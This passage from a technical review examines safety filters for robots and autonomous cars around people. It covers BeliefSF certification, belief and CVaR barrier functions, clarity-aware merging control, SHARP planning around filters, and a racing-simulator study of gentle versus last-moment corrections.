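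If the test used a perfect worst-case adversary, no other person restricted to the same actions could cause a worse outcome from the same starting point. A test with a learned adversary does not guarantee this. It is also hard to define whether someone is milder than the adversary, because that depends on how their movements affect this particular filter.

An ordinary rider can be more dangerous than one who hides their type, because hiding keeps the filter cautious. A rider who waits at the kerb and then sets off at full speed means no harm, but violates the inference hypothesis if the filter ruled out the rider type during the wait.

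Hu's direct certification of BeliefSF is sensitive to such behaviour. The simulated person left the bound in about 2.4% of runs, and the certificate allowed a failure rate of up to 2.66%. If the failure rates inside and outside the bound did not change, the true failure rate would exceed 2.66% once people left the bound in more than about 3% of runs. Ordinary people who leave the bound might cause fewer collisions than an adversary does, but Hu does not measure this.

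JIST, the version that certifies only the trusted inference region, also depends on the simulated person, because its classifier used simulated runs to learn where inference fails. Real people might leave the bound from quite different starting situations, in which case the classifier would accept some starts it should reject. Certification would not detect these errors, because its test runs also use a simulated person.

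### Crowds, hardware and real people

In their three-car scenes, Hu and colleagues treated only the nearest car as the adversary. This can miss dangers that two road users create together. For example, a car might be able to avoid one person only by swerving left and another only by swerving right. Checking each person separately would show a safe escape both times, but the car can't swerve both ways at once. Changing the adversary during the encounter also invalidates the induction proof, because a state that is safe with respect to one car may not be safe with respect to the next.

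Including everyone in one game would avoid this problem but make the state much larger. In the crossing scene, the state has five numbers for the car and thirteen for each person, two for position and eleven for beliefs. It would therefore grow from 18 numbers with one person to 44 with three, and the inference would also have to allow for people reacting to one another.

Neither BeliefSF paper includes a physical robot or human participants. Hu and colleagues leave to future work the use of camera images and imperfect observations, such as when a person is hidden behind an object. These matter particularly for a belief-space filter because a robot has no new evidence about someone it cannot see, and a sensor error, rather than anything the person did, may change its belief.

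Engineers could start by running the inference on recordings of real crossings and counting how often people leave the inferred control bound. If nobody left it in 99 independent recordings, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of people at similar crossings would. However, the people in these recordings were mostly responding to human drivers, and they might behave differently in front of a car with this filter.

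## Filters that limit risk instead of guarding against the worst case

BeliefSF uses the robot's probabilities only to decide which types to guard against. Other filters let the robot accept a small chance of harm, and use the probabilities to limit either that chance or how bad the outcome is on average in the worst cases.

### A barrier on the belief

An ordinary control barrier function limits how fast the robot may use up its safety margin in a known physical state. Vahs, Pek and Tumova (2023), in *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control*, replace the state with a belief $b$, here a probability distribution over the states the robot might be in. A belief control barrier function $h_b(b)$ is at or above zero on a set of acceptable beliefs. For every belief in that set, the robot must have an action $u$ that satisfies

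$$\dot h_b(b,u) \ge -h_b(b).$$

Suppose a drone flies towards a wall 2 metres away and is allowed at most a 10% chance of hitting it. Its estimated position is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the barrier function is $h_b = 2 - \mu - 1.28\,\sigma$. The mean has to stay 0.38 metres short of the wall if $\sigma$ is 0.3 metres, but only 0.13 metres short if $\sigma$ is 0.1 metres.

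Between measurements, the belief changes predictably and the barrier keeps it in the acceptable set. A new measurement changes the belief abruptly, and the robot cannot control what the sensor will read. In an example with a 1% risk limit, Vahs and colleagues calculate that a belief on the edge of the set has up to a 9% chance of leaving it at the next measurement. They therefore keep the belief some distance inside the set. In 100 simulated runs past an obstacle, the robot collided once without this margin and never with it.

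A real drone with this filter flew through a U-shaped corridor 20 times without a collision, despite noisy position readings. It also stopped in front of an obstacle and took five to ten seconds to get around it. The uncertainty in these tests came only from sensors and disturbances such as wind, not from people.

### Averaging the worst outcomes

A limit on the chance of harm ignores how bad the harm is. A 4% chance of brushing someone's sleeve and a 4% chance of hitting them at full speed both satisfy a 5% limit. Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, takes severity into account by averaging the worst $\alpha$ share of outcomes. For a Gaussian safety margin with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

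$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \mu - \sigma\,\frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha},$$

where $\phi$ is the standard bell curve and $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the point with a share $\alpha$ of the curve to its left. At $\alpha = 5\%$ the fraction is about 2.06. A margin with a mean of 3 metres and a standard deviation of 1 metre therefore has a tail average of about 0.94 metres. Halving the standard deviation raises the tail average to about 1.97 metres.

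If the filter requires a tail average of at least zero, better inference gives the robot more freedom to move. The mean margin must be at least 2.06 metres when the standard deviation is 1 metre, and at least 1.03 metres when it is 0.5 metres. But this holds only if the new evidence doesn't change the mean. A robot that becomes sure a driver is aggressive may have a narrower distribution around a much smaller mean margin.

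A tail average of at least zero also means the chance of a negative margin is at most $\alpha$, because a larger share of negative outcomes would make the average negative. The limit is tighter for a Gaussian margin. *DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula by which a 5% tail average of zero corresponds to about a 2% chance of a negative margin.

*Risk-Averse Planning via CVaR Barrier Functions* (2020) is an early work that builds this measure into a barrier function, and it applies the method to two-legged robots. In discrete time, the condition requires the tail average of the next margin to be at least $(1-\gamma)$ times the current margin. With a strict $\alpha$, a robot in a crowd may have no action that satisfies this condition. In *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions* (2025), Wang, Kim and colleagues therefore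 start with $\alpha$ near zero and raise it until some action qualifies, up to a fixed maximum. The robot then accepts the most risk where it has the least room to move, and it may still have no qualifying action at the maximum $\alpha$.

Han, Vahs and Tumova (2025), in *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions*, tested how much the choice of risk measure matters. A simulated underwater robot had to get past a moving object whose position it could only estimate, using 1,000 samples. The robot collided in 70 of 100 runs with a filter that used the average margin, and in 2 with a filter that limited the chance of harm to 10%. It collided once with a filter that limited the average of the worst 10% of outcomes, but ran out of time in 10 runs.

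The object did not react to the robot. When it moved 20% faster than the robot's model assumed, the filter with the 10% limit collided in 11 of 100 runs. A more robust version collided once. It allowed for an error of up to nine percentage points in the estimated distribution, which amounts to lowering the limit from 10% to 1%. So the designer can protect against a wrong model by moving closer to the worst case. (Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets*, extend the approach to an unknown and changing number of objects.)

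A limit on the risk of each decision can also give only a weak guarantee about a whole encounter. Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty*, limit the tail average of the smallest safety margin over a planning horizon, given a belief about a fixed hidden quantity. They bound the risk of repeated planning by adding up the failure probabilities, so at 5% per plan the bound reaches 100% after 20 plans and no longer guarantees anything. Their hidden quantity is physical. It is the position of a slot into which a simulated robot arm pushes an object. The arm succeeded in 82% of trials with a strict limit and 55% with a lax one. Their proof covers the exact problem, and they state that the sampling method that runs on the robot does not guarantee the constraint.

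### Clarity-aware control

Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, apply the tail average to a car that merges or crosses an intersection in front of a human driver. The hidden characteristic $\theta$ is a number on a scale from cooperative to aggressive. The car's belief about it is Gaussian with variance $P$, and Wang and colleagues define clarity as

$$c = \frac{1}{1+P}.$$

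Clarity approaches 1 as the car becomes sure of the driver. The barrier function compares the tail average of the safety margin $Z$ with a required minimum:

$$h = \text{CVaR}_{5\%}(Z) - \Big(h_{\text{safe}} + \kappa\big(\tfrac{1}{c}-1\big)\Big).$$

The last term is a buffer equal to $\kappa P$, which shrinks as clarity grows. Suppose $h_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.5 metres and $\kappa$ is 1 metre. At a variance of 1, the clarity is 0.5 and the required tail average is 1.5 metres. The margin from the earlier example fails because its tail average is only 0.94 metres. At a variance of 0.25, the clarity is 0.8 and the requirement drops to 0.75 metres, so the same margin passes. In practice the tail average may also rise as the variance falls, because uncertainty about the driver widens the distribution of $Z$.

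The planner looks several seconds ahead and adds a cost proportional to $1-c$ at each step. This cost favors probing because the car's actions affect both how clearly it sees the other driver and how strongly that driver's response depends on $\theta$. The benefit of probing shrinks as the car learns. An observation that raises the precision $1/P$ from 1 to 2 raises clarity from 0.50 to 0.67, but one that raises it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.03. Wang and colleagues prove that probing can raise the rest of the planning cost by at most $1-c$ times the weight on information, plus the solver's error. The car therefore needs no separate rule for when to stop probing.

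They ran 500 simulations per planner in each of two scenes, 5,000 in all.

| Planner | Merges completed | Collisions when merging | Intersections crossed | Collisions at intersections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity-aware control | 94.6% | 1.2% | 93.2% | 1.4% |
| Learns the driver's parameters (D-MPPI) | 92.6% | 1.4% | 91.6% | 1.6% |
| Hu and Fisac's dual-control method (ID-SMPC) | 91.4% | 1.6% | 90.4% | 1.6% |
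| Probes with fixed safety limits (AIG-MPC) | 86.6% | 3.0% | 84.4% | 3.2% |
| Limits tail risk without modelling the driver (RA-MPPI) | 85.6% | 3.2% | 82.6% | 3.8% |

Clarity-aware control had 6 collisions when merging and 7 at intersections, while D-MPPI had 7 and 8. A difference of one collision in 500 runs is no evidence that either planner is safer, and D-MPPI was faster in both scenes. Clarity-aware control's advantage over the last two planners is more convincing.

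In a separate set of 2,880 runs, Wang and colleagues tested their method with parts removed. The full method collided in 0.9% of runs and took 5.6 seconds on average. A version with a fixed tail-risk margin collided in 0.5% of runs but took 7.9 seconds, which is the usual trade-off between permissiveness and safety. A version that probed without the adaptive buffer collided in 2.1% of runs.

These tests may not reveal a weakness in the buffer. The model treats $\theta$ as constant, so the variance can only fall as observations arrive, whatever the driver does. If a driver suddenly acts out of character, the estimate of $\theta$ changes but the clarity does not drop, so the buffer stays small. By contrast, Fisac and colleagues' quadcopter became more cautious in such cases.

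### A constraint the car may break

The barrier condition in clarity-aware control contains a slack variable $\zeta$:

$$h_{k+1} \ge (1-\gamma)\,h_k - \zeta_k, \qquad \zeta_k \ge 0.$$

The planner can make $\zeta$ arbitrarily large, but it incurs a penalty proportional to $\zeta$. The optimisation therefore always has a solution, and the car always gets a command. But the planner now weighs the safety condition against its other objectives, so the car may violate the condition when meeting it is impossible or would incur a larger penalty. If $h$ falls below zero, the tail average no longer meets its requirement, and the limit on the chance of a negative margin no longer holds.

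The paper's two theorems bound the cost of probing and the extra cost of not knowing the driver's true characteristic, but not the number of collisions. If the slack were zero at every step and $h$ started at or above zero, the chance of a negative margin at any one moment would be at most 5% according to the car's belief. The actual chance could be higher if that belief were wrong.

In the 2023 obstacle test, Vahs and colleagues also ran a planner that limited the chance of a collision over a longer horizon. It collided three times in 100 runs, which they attribute to the planner relaxing that limit when it found no solution.

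### When only the robot's own state is uncertain

Two other methods from 2026 give probabilistic guarantees, but for robots with poor sensors and no people around. In *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026) consider a robot that must reach a goal and avoid a forbidden area without knowing its own exact position. Their method has three layers. The first drives the estimated position to the goal. The second moves the robot to places where it can locate itself, using a learned function that should decrease on average until the belief is narrow enough. The third, a belief barrier, corrects any unsafe command.

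The belief consists of thousands of particles, each a possible state of the robot. For each particle, the filter records the smallest safety margin since the last measurement. It then ranks the particles by that margin and chooses an action that keeps, say, the safest 99% out of the forbidden area. By conformal prediction, the real robot then has at least a 99% chance of staying out until the next measurement.

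The guarantee weakens with each measurement. After $M$ of them it is $0.99^M$, which is about 61% after 50 measurements, or ten seconds at five per second. To guarantee 95% over the same period, the designer needs about 99.9% per interval and at least 975 particles. (The formula printed for this conversion has a slip. It would give 94.2% per interval, and the guarantee over all 50 would then be 5%.)

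The proof assumes that the particles are independent samples from the true belief, which is only approximately true for a finite number of particles. It also assumes that a barrier function is available for a robot that knows its state, that the optimisation always has a solution, and that a measurement never makes a safe belief unsafe. Vahs and colleagues say they never saw this last assumption fail, but the 9% in their 2023 example shows that it can.

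The simulations covered two environments, with 100 runs in each. In the first, the robot gets its best readings right beside the forbidden area, and in the second it measures only its distance to an antenna.

| Controller | Safe arrivals, first environment | Safe arrivals, antenna |
|---|---|---|
| All three layers | 99% | 95% |
| Without the safety filter | 3% | 40% |
| Without information gathering | 51% | 5% |
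| Best tree-search planner | 56% | 0% |

In a third environment, the robot could locate itself only by bumping into walls, an approach that does not carry over to pedestrians. The team had to lower the required safety per interval to 90% because otherwise the robot would not have moved at all, so risk limits can freeze a robot just as worst-case filters can. The method also worked on a real floating platform, with 8,000 particles and a filter that ran 50 times a second.

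*Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* (Jahanshahi and Chen, 2026) combines a statistical bound on estimation error with a worst-case game. Jahanshahi and Chen ran 500 simulations in which they knew the robot's true state, and recorded the largest estimation error in each. Conformal prediction then gave a radius of 0.0742 that should cover the largest error in a new run with at least 95% probability. The filter enlarges every obstacle by roughly this radius and solves the safety game for the estimated state, assuming the worst disturbance the error bounds allow. The resulting value function also serves as the barrier function.

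The robot is guaranteed to avoid the obstacles for the whole five seconds with a probability of at least 95%. This guarantee does not weaken with each measurement, because the calibration uses the largest error in a whole run. It holds only if the new run comes from the same conditions as the calibration runs and the designer's bounds on how errors grow between measurements are correct. Jahanshahi and Chen point out that a positive slack removes the guarantee.

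The test robot had only four state variables, two for position and two for velocity, and had to steer between round obstacles. The paper reports that the robot was safe more than 95% of the time but gives no exact failure rate. The method uses a grid, so it has the same limit on dimension as the exact safety game.

The filter's actions could change the estimation errors, which would mean calibrating again. This problem does not arise in this test because the control input cancels out of the estimation error, but it would arise with a person who reacts to the robot.

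### How the risk limits compare with BeliefSF

| | BeliefSF | Clarity-aware control | Layered controller | Barrier-value filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is uncertain | The person's type and next action | The driver's characteristic | The robot's own state | The robot's own state |
| Main assumption | The next action lies in the inferred control bound | The driver follows the response model and the belief is well calibrated | The particles represent the true belief | New runs resemble the calibration runs |
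| Guarantee | No failure, if the value function is exact | Limits on planning cost only | A safety probability that falls with each measurement | 95% over five seconds |
| Computation | Networks trained beforehand | Optimisation over several seconds at every step | Small optimisation at every step | Grid solved beforehand, small optimisation at every step |
| Size of the tests | 18 and 200 numbers | Two vehicles and one hidden number | Over 10,000 numbers | 4 numbers |

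The layered controller can handle so many numbers because its safety filter checks only the current action, whereas BeliefSF computes what the belief might become over the rest of the encounter. The layered controller can skip that computation because the designer supplies a barrier function, but finding one for a car facing a person who might change course is most of the problem.

Clarity-aware control looks ahead, which is slow. The average solver time was 0.32 seconds when merging and 0.65 seconds at intersections. If these are times per decision, as seems likely, the solver is too slow for a car that needs a command every 0.1 seconds.

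The methods differ most in how they treat rare actions. In the invented crossing example, a pedestrian leaves the car at least 3 metres of margin, while a rider who dashes could go 6 metres beyond the edge of the car's path, a margin of −6. The table compares a limit on the worst 5% of outcomes with BeliefSF at a threshold of 0.2, assuming that everyone who doesn't dash leaves exactly 3 metres.

| Belief in rider | Share of riders who dash | Average of the worst 5% | Tail-average limit | BeliefSF |
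|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | all | −6.0 m | brakes | continues |
| 0.12 | 1 in 10 | 0.8 m | continues | continues |
| 0.27 | 1 in 10 | −1.9 m | brakes | brakes |
| 0.27 | 1 in 25 | 1.1 m | continues | brakes |

In the first row, the worst-case filter is the less cautious of the two because it no longer accounts for the rider at all. In the last row, it is the more cautious because it guards against the dash no matter how few riders attempt it.

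To use a risk limit, the designer has to know how often riders dash, not only that they can, and an error in that frequency can change the decision. A 5% limit is also lax. In the last row, the car accepts a dash in about one crossing in ninety, whereas at $\alpha = 1\%$ it would brake. But as $\alpha$ gets smaller, the filter depends on rarer behaviour, about which the designer has less data, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero, the filter guards against the worst possible outcome.

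The papers on clarity-aware control, the layered controller and the barrier-value filter do not test BeliefSF, and their published failure rates can't be used to rank it against those methods because the tests differ. BeliefSF's main test, for example, used an adversary trained to exploit the robot's belief, but the tests of clarity-aware control did not.

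## How the task planner and the filter affect each other

Designers usually build a filter without reference to the task, whether it guards against the worst case or limits risk. Hu writes that this separation lets robots operate safely around people "with minimal impact on task efficiency". The size of that impact depends partly on the task planner. A planner that ignores the filter can cause repeated overrides, each of which can take time, use energy and reduce comfort.

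### What an override costs

In an invented example, a car travels at 10 metres per second and is 30 metres from a point where someone is crossing the road. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. If the planner ignores the filter, the car holds its speed for two seconds and reaches the last point where it can brake in time, with the person still in the way. The filter then brakes fully. The car stops at the crossing point four seconds after the start, just as the person gets clear, and then accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. It is 25 metres past the crossing point 9.0 seconds after the start.

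A planner that predicts the override can slow the car gently from the start, at 1.5 metres per second squared. After four seconds the car is 2 metres short of the crossing point and moving at 4 metres per second. The filter never intervenes, because the car could always have stopped in time. It gets to the same place after 7.6 seconds.

Slowing early can also waste time. If the person is out of the way after only two seconds, the first car never brakes and arrives after 5.5 seconds, while the second takes 6.0. If this wait and the longer one are the only possibilities, slowing early is faster on average when the longer wait has a probability above about 27%. A good planner therefore has to predict what both the filter and the person will do.

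### Planning around the filter

The SHARP method of Hu, Nakamura and Fisac does this by making the filter part of the planning problem. (The name stands for shielding-aware robust planning, and "shielding" is another word for safety filtering.) The planner minimises the expected cost over the next $N$ steps:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} c(x_k,u_k) + c_F(x_N)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad u_k = \phi\big(x_k,\ \pi_k(x_k,b_k)\big).$$

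Here $c$ is the cost of one step, $c_F$ is the cost of the final state, $\pi_k$ is the action the planner proposes and $\phi$ is the filter. Because of the constraint, the total cost is computed from the actions that come out of the filter, so if a proposed action would trigger full braking, the total includes the cost of full braking.

The expectation is over the other driver's possible actions, which the planner predicts from the robot's belief and the noisily rational model. Because the belief changes along the plan, the robot can plan to wait until it knows more, for example by following a driver until their preferred lane is clear.

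Solving this exactly would take far too much computation, so SHARP uses two approximations. Before the drive, a program computes a table of costs on the assumption that all uncertainty about the driver disappears after one step. This is too optimistic, but it provides a rough driving policy and an estimate of the costs beyond the planning horizon. During the drive, the planner uses both to build a tree of possible futures with at most 70 nodes:

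1. It simulates one future in which the robot follows the rough policy and the other driver always takes the most probable action. It updates the belief at each step.
2. Wherever the robot's action would trigger the filter, it marks the node and uses the fallback's action instead.
3. It goes back to an early node and simulates several other actions for the driver. It keeps the future that differs most from those already in the tree, because very different futures tend to involve different overrides.
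4. Once the tree is full, it optimises the robot's actions in all the futures together, weighted by probability. Futures that share a node must share the robot's action there, since the robot cannot yet know which one will happen.
5. The robot takes the first action, and the process starts again.

In the fourth step, the planner replaces the filter at the marked nodes with a simple linear limit on how fast the car may approach the edge of the safe set. The plan may break this limit at a penalty. The real filter still checks every action before the car takes it, so a mistake in the tree can waste time but cannot by itself cause a collision.

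Hu, Nakamura and Fisac tested SHARP on highway overtaking and at an intersection, each with 50 recorded drivers from the Waymo dataset. They compared it with a planner that left safety entirely to the filter and with one that also had a penalty for predicted collisions. All three planners used the same filter and inference. On the highway, SHARP had lower costs and triggered fewer overrides than the planner with the penalty. Penalizing closeness is a poor substitute for anticipating the filter because it also discourages positions that the filter would allow.

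The paper reports an average improvement of at least 16% over a state-of-the-art baseline across all scenarios. That baseline is probably the planner that left safety to the filter, since the paper measures cost reductions against it. The improvement over the planner with the penalty may be smaller. The cost is a weighted score, so the figure does not mean 16% less travel time.

SHARP assumes that the other driver does not react to the robot, and recorded drivers cannot react. SHARP still did better in 50 more trials with a simulated driver that followed a standard car-following model and changed lanes at random. Computing a plan took 60 milliseconds on average, well within the simulation's 0.2-second time step.

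### Planning to learn about the driver

SHARP cannot plan a probe because its predictions leave out the robot's influence on the driver. In Hu and Fisac's dual-control planner, both the predicted actions and their probabilities depend on what the robot does, so the optimisation can find that moving closer would make the driver's response more informative.

The tree branches only over the first few steps. After that, each future continues without new branches or further learning from observations. *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) also stops branching early, because the number of futures grows exponentially. With three branches per node, four steps give 81 futures and ten steps give 59,049.

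In one of Hu and Fisac's highway trials, the robot took six seconds to overtake a driver who was willing to make room. With a planner that did not probe, the robot was still behind that driver when the trial ended after ten seconds. Over sets of 100 trials, the planners that probed had a better trade-off between cost and collisions than those that did not. The planner with an explicit bonus for information had consistently higher costs than Hu and Fisac's, which has no such bonus.

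Those tests had a penalty for collisions but no safety filter. Hu and Fisac report a collision rate "always below 15%", even with the least cautious settings, but that is still far too high for a real car. Planning was also slow. Each 0.2-second time step took about 0.48 seconds to plan with one other road user and 4 seconds with three.

Hu, Isele and colleagues (2023), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning*, add a filter and combine dual control with an improved SHARP that accounts for the other driver's reactions. They illustrate the need for both with four overtaking trials, in which the other car would make way once the robot came close enough:

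| Filter | Planner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | Not aware of any filter | No guarantee against a collision |
| Yes | Anticipates overrides, does not probe | Too cautious, fails to overtake |
| Yes | Probes, does not anticipate overrides | Overtakes aggressively, with near misses and emergency overrides |
| Yes | Probes and anticipates overrides | Best balance of safety and efficiency |

A probe often takes the robot close to the other car, where the filter is most likely to intervene. If the planner does not account for this, the robot has to make an emergency manoeuvre on top of the detour for the probe. The team also ran the method on real cars at one-tenth scale.

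### Using the belief in the plan or in the filter

In SHARP and its dual-control extension, the planner uses the belief, while the filter guards against everything the other driver might do within a fixed bound. In BeliefSF, the filter uses the belief to narrow what it guards against, and the task planner can ignore the belief.

A wrong belief therefore has different consequences with SHARP and with BeliefSF. A robot with SHARP that wrongly expects a driver to stay in the left lane plans badly and is overridden by the filter more often, whereas a robot with BeliefSF that has wrongly ruled out a Segway rider may hit one. However, with SHARP, no plan can give the robot more room than the worst-case filter allows. If someone waits at the kerb indefinitely, the car stays stopped even with the best plan.

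An engineer could combine SHARP and BeliefSF. SHARP can use any working filter, and its tree already stores a belief at every node, so the planner could check BeliefSF's value there. It could then predict that the filter will become more permissive, for example that one more second of watching will rule out the rider and let the car through. With dual control, the planner could look for actions that make this happen sooner. None of these papers tests the combination.

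The combination would remove a layer of protection, though. A planner that exploits a permissive filter will tend to choose states that are safe only if the belief is right, so a wrong belief would cause errors in both the plan and the filter. The planner might also favor states where the learned safety value is too high. The engineer would have to repeat Hu's certification runs with the new planner.

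### Training behind the filter

A task policy can also learn to work with a filter by trial and error, without a model of the filter. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues proved that this need not reduce long-run performance. In their proof, a perfect filter never changes a safe action, so every safe policy can still be used. The filter also makes every unsafe policy safe. The best performance possible with the filter is therefore the best that any safe policy can achieve.

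The policy needs no information about how the filter works, but it has to train with the filter in place. A policy trained without one may keep proposing unsafe actions and make the robot oscillate, as Oh, Nguyen and colleagues point out. Their theorem assumes that the way the environment responds doesn't change over time, which would not hold if people changed their behaviour as they got used to the robot. With BeliefSF, the policy would also need the belief as an input, because the filter's response depends on it.

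*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to robots that compete. Two four-legged robots play on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres, and each tries to reach the other's end line first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The method, S2C, first trains a filter against a worst-case opponent. It then trains the task policy with that filter active, without any reward or penalty for safety, and keeps the same filter active after training.

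Their theorem concerns equilibria, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. An equilibrium of the game with perfect filters is also an equilibrium of the original game if both players use only safe strategies. If another safe strategy did better, the player could also have used it with the filter in place. The theorem does not cover imperfect filters or opponents who use unsafe strategies.

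Wu and colleagues compared S2C with four methods that each train one policy for both safety and winning. They also tested those policies with S2C's filter added only after training. In the table, the first number is the result without the filter and the second is the result with it. The second game has one attacker and one defender.

| Training method | Wins, symmetric game | Safe games | Wins, attack and defence | Safe games |
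|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C (filter throughout) | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Game ends at a violation | 56.0% / 51.3% | 84.2% / 87.6% | 68.1% / 46.0% | 69.7% / 69.1% |
| Penalty for violations | 52.8% / 53.5% | 75.9% / 89.2% | 51.4% / 41.6% | 68.9% / 76.6% |
| Fixed violation budget (CPO) | 37.6% / 40.5% | 65.3% / 84.3% | 22.3% / 30.6% | 46.9% / 71.4% |
| Violation budget with adaptive penalty | 37.2% / 44.6% | 69.1% / 91.5% | 63.0% / 49.5% | 67.6% / 75.7% |

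Adding the filter after training usually made the robots safer, but in the attack-and-defence game it lowered the win rates of three of the four methods by 10 to 22 percentage points. Wu and colleagues found that these policies kept proposing unsafe actions in some states, so the filter intervened often and made them play worse.

The results support separating safety from the task in the design, since S2C's task policy had no safety objective and still won most often. However, they give no reason to expect a finished task controller to perform as before once a filter is attached. An engineer who replaces the filter may also have to retrain the controller. Even S2C broke a safety rule in 10 to 12% of its simulated games, because its filter was a learned approximation.

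Wu and colleagues also had a real robot play against a person, ten times as attacker and ten times as defender. With S2C, the robot succeeded in seven trials in each role and stayed safe in eight as attacker and nine as defender. With the next best method, it succeeded in five as attacker and six as defender. S2C's lead could be due to chance because there were so few trials.

### Gentle corrections or last-moment overrides

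How the filter intervenes also affects how much it interferes with the task. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter that assists a human driver in a racing simulator. Like the learned barrier filter for four-legged robots described earlier, it picks the action closest to the proposed one, here the driver's, that keeps enough of the safety value. The driver may use up at most 30% of that value per step, so the filter starts correcting before the last moment. In practice, it searches only between the driver's action and the fallback's, because a wider search with the learned values was not safe enough.

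The study compared this filter with one that switched to the fallback at the last moment, using the same learned values for both. Of the 83 participants, 29 drove with the gentle filter, 29 with the switching filter and 25 with none. Each drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes in the assigned condition and another five minutes without help. All of them were told only that they might receive AI assistance in the middle session.

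Drivers using the gentle filter had almost no failures, significantly fewer than drivers without help. The two filters did not differ significantly in failures. The gentle filter was active 30.3% of the time, compared with 19.7% for the switching filter, but its average correction was smaller (0.184 compared with 0.305 on the study's scale). If these averages cover only the moments of intervention, as the wording suggests, the gentle filter's total correction was only about 7% lower, and the main difference was that it spread its corrections over more time.

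Drivers with the gentle filter felt more in control, found the drive smoother and were more satisfied than those with the switching filter. They were also more satisfied than unassisted drivers. Their ratings for control and smoothness did not differ significantly from the unassisted group's, and Oh, Lidard and colleagues conclude that the filter did not reduce either. However, with fewer than 30 people per group, the study could have missed a modest reduction.

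Neither filter significantly changed lap times. In the last session, both groups that had received help became slower, while the unassisted group kept improving. This may reflect over-reliance, but it was not statistically significant either.

Some of this should carry over to a self-driving car near pedestrians. Its passengers would feel the same jolts from late braking, and small corrections would change the task planner's route less. A gentle version of BeliefSF would, like the switching version, have to account for every action in the inferred control bound.

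The findings about control do not apply to pedestrians, because a pedestrian gives the car no commands for the filter to change. The study also provides little evidence about safety around other people. Neither filter significantly reduced collisions with the computer-controlled opponent. The filter from Oh, Lidard and colleagues was deliberately not trained against a hostile opponent, because a car that guards against being rammed from the side can never overtake.

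Pedestrians also respond to how a car slows down. Someone at the kerb may take early, gentle braking as an invitation to cross, but may step back if the car brakes late. The racing study did not measure such reactions, so its results cannot show which filter would be safer or faster at a crossing.
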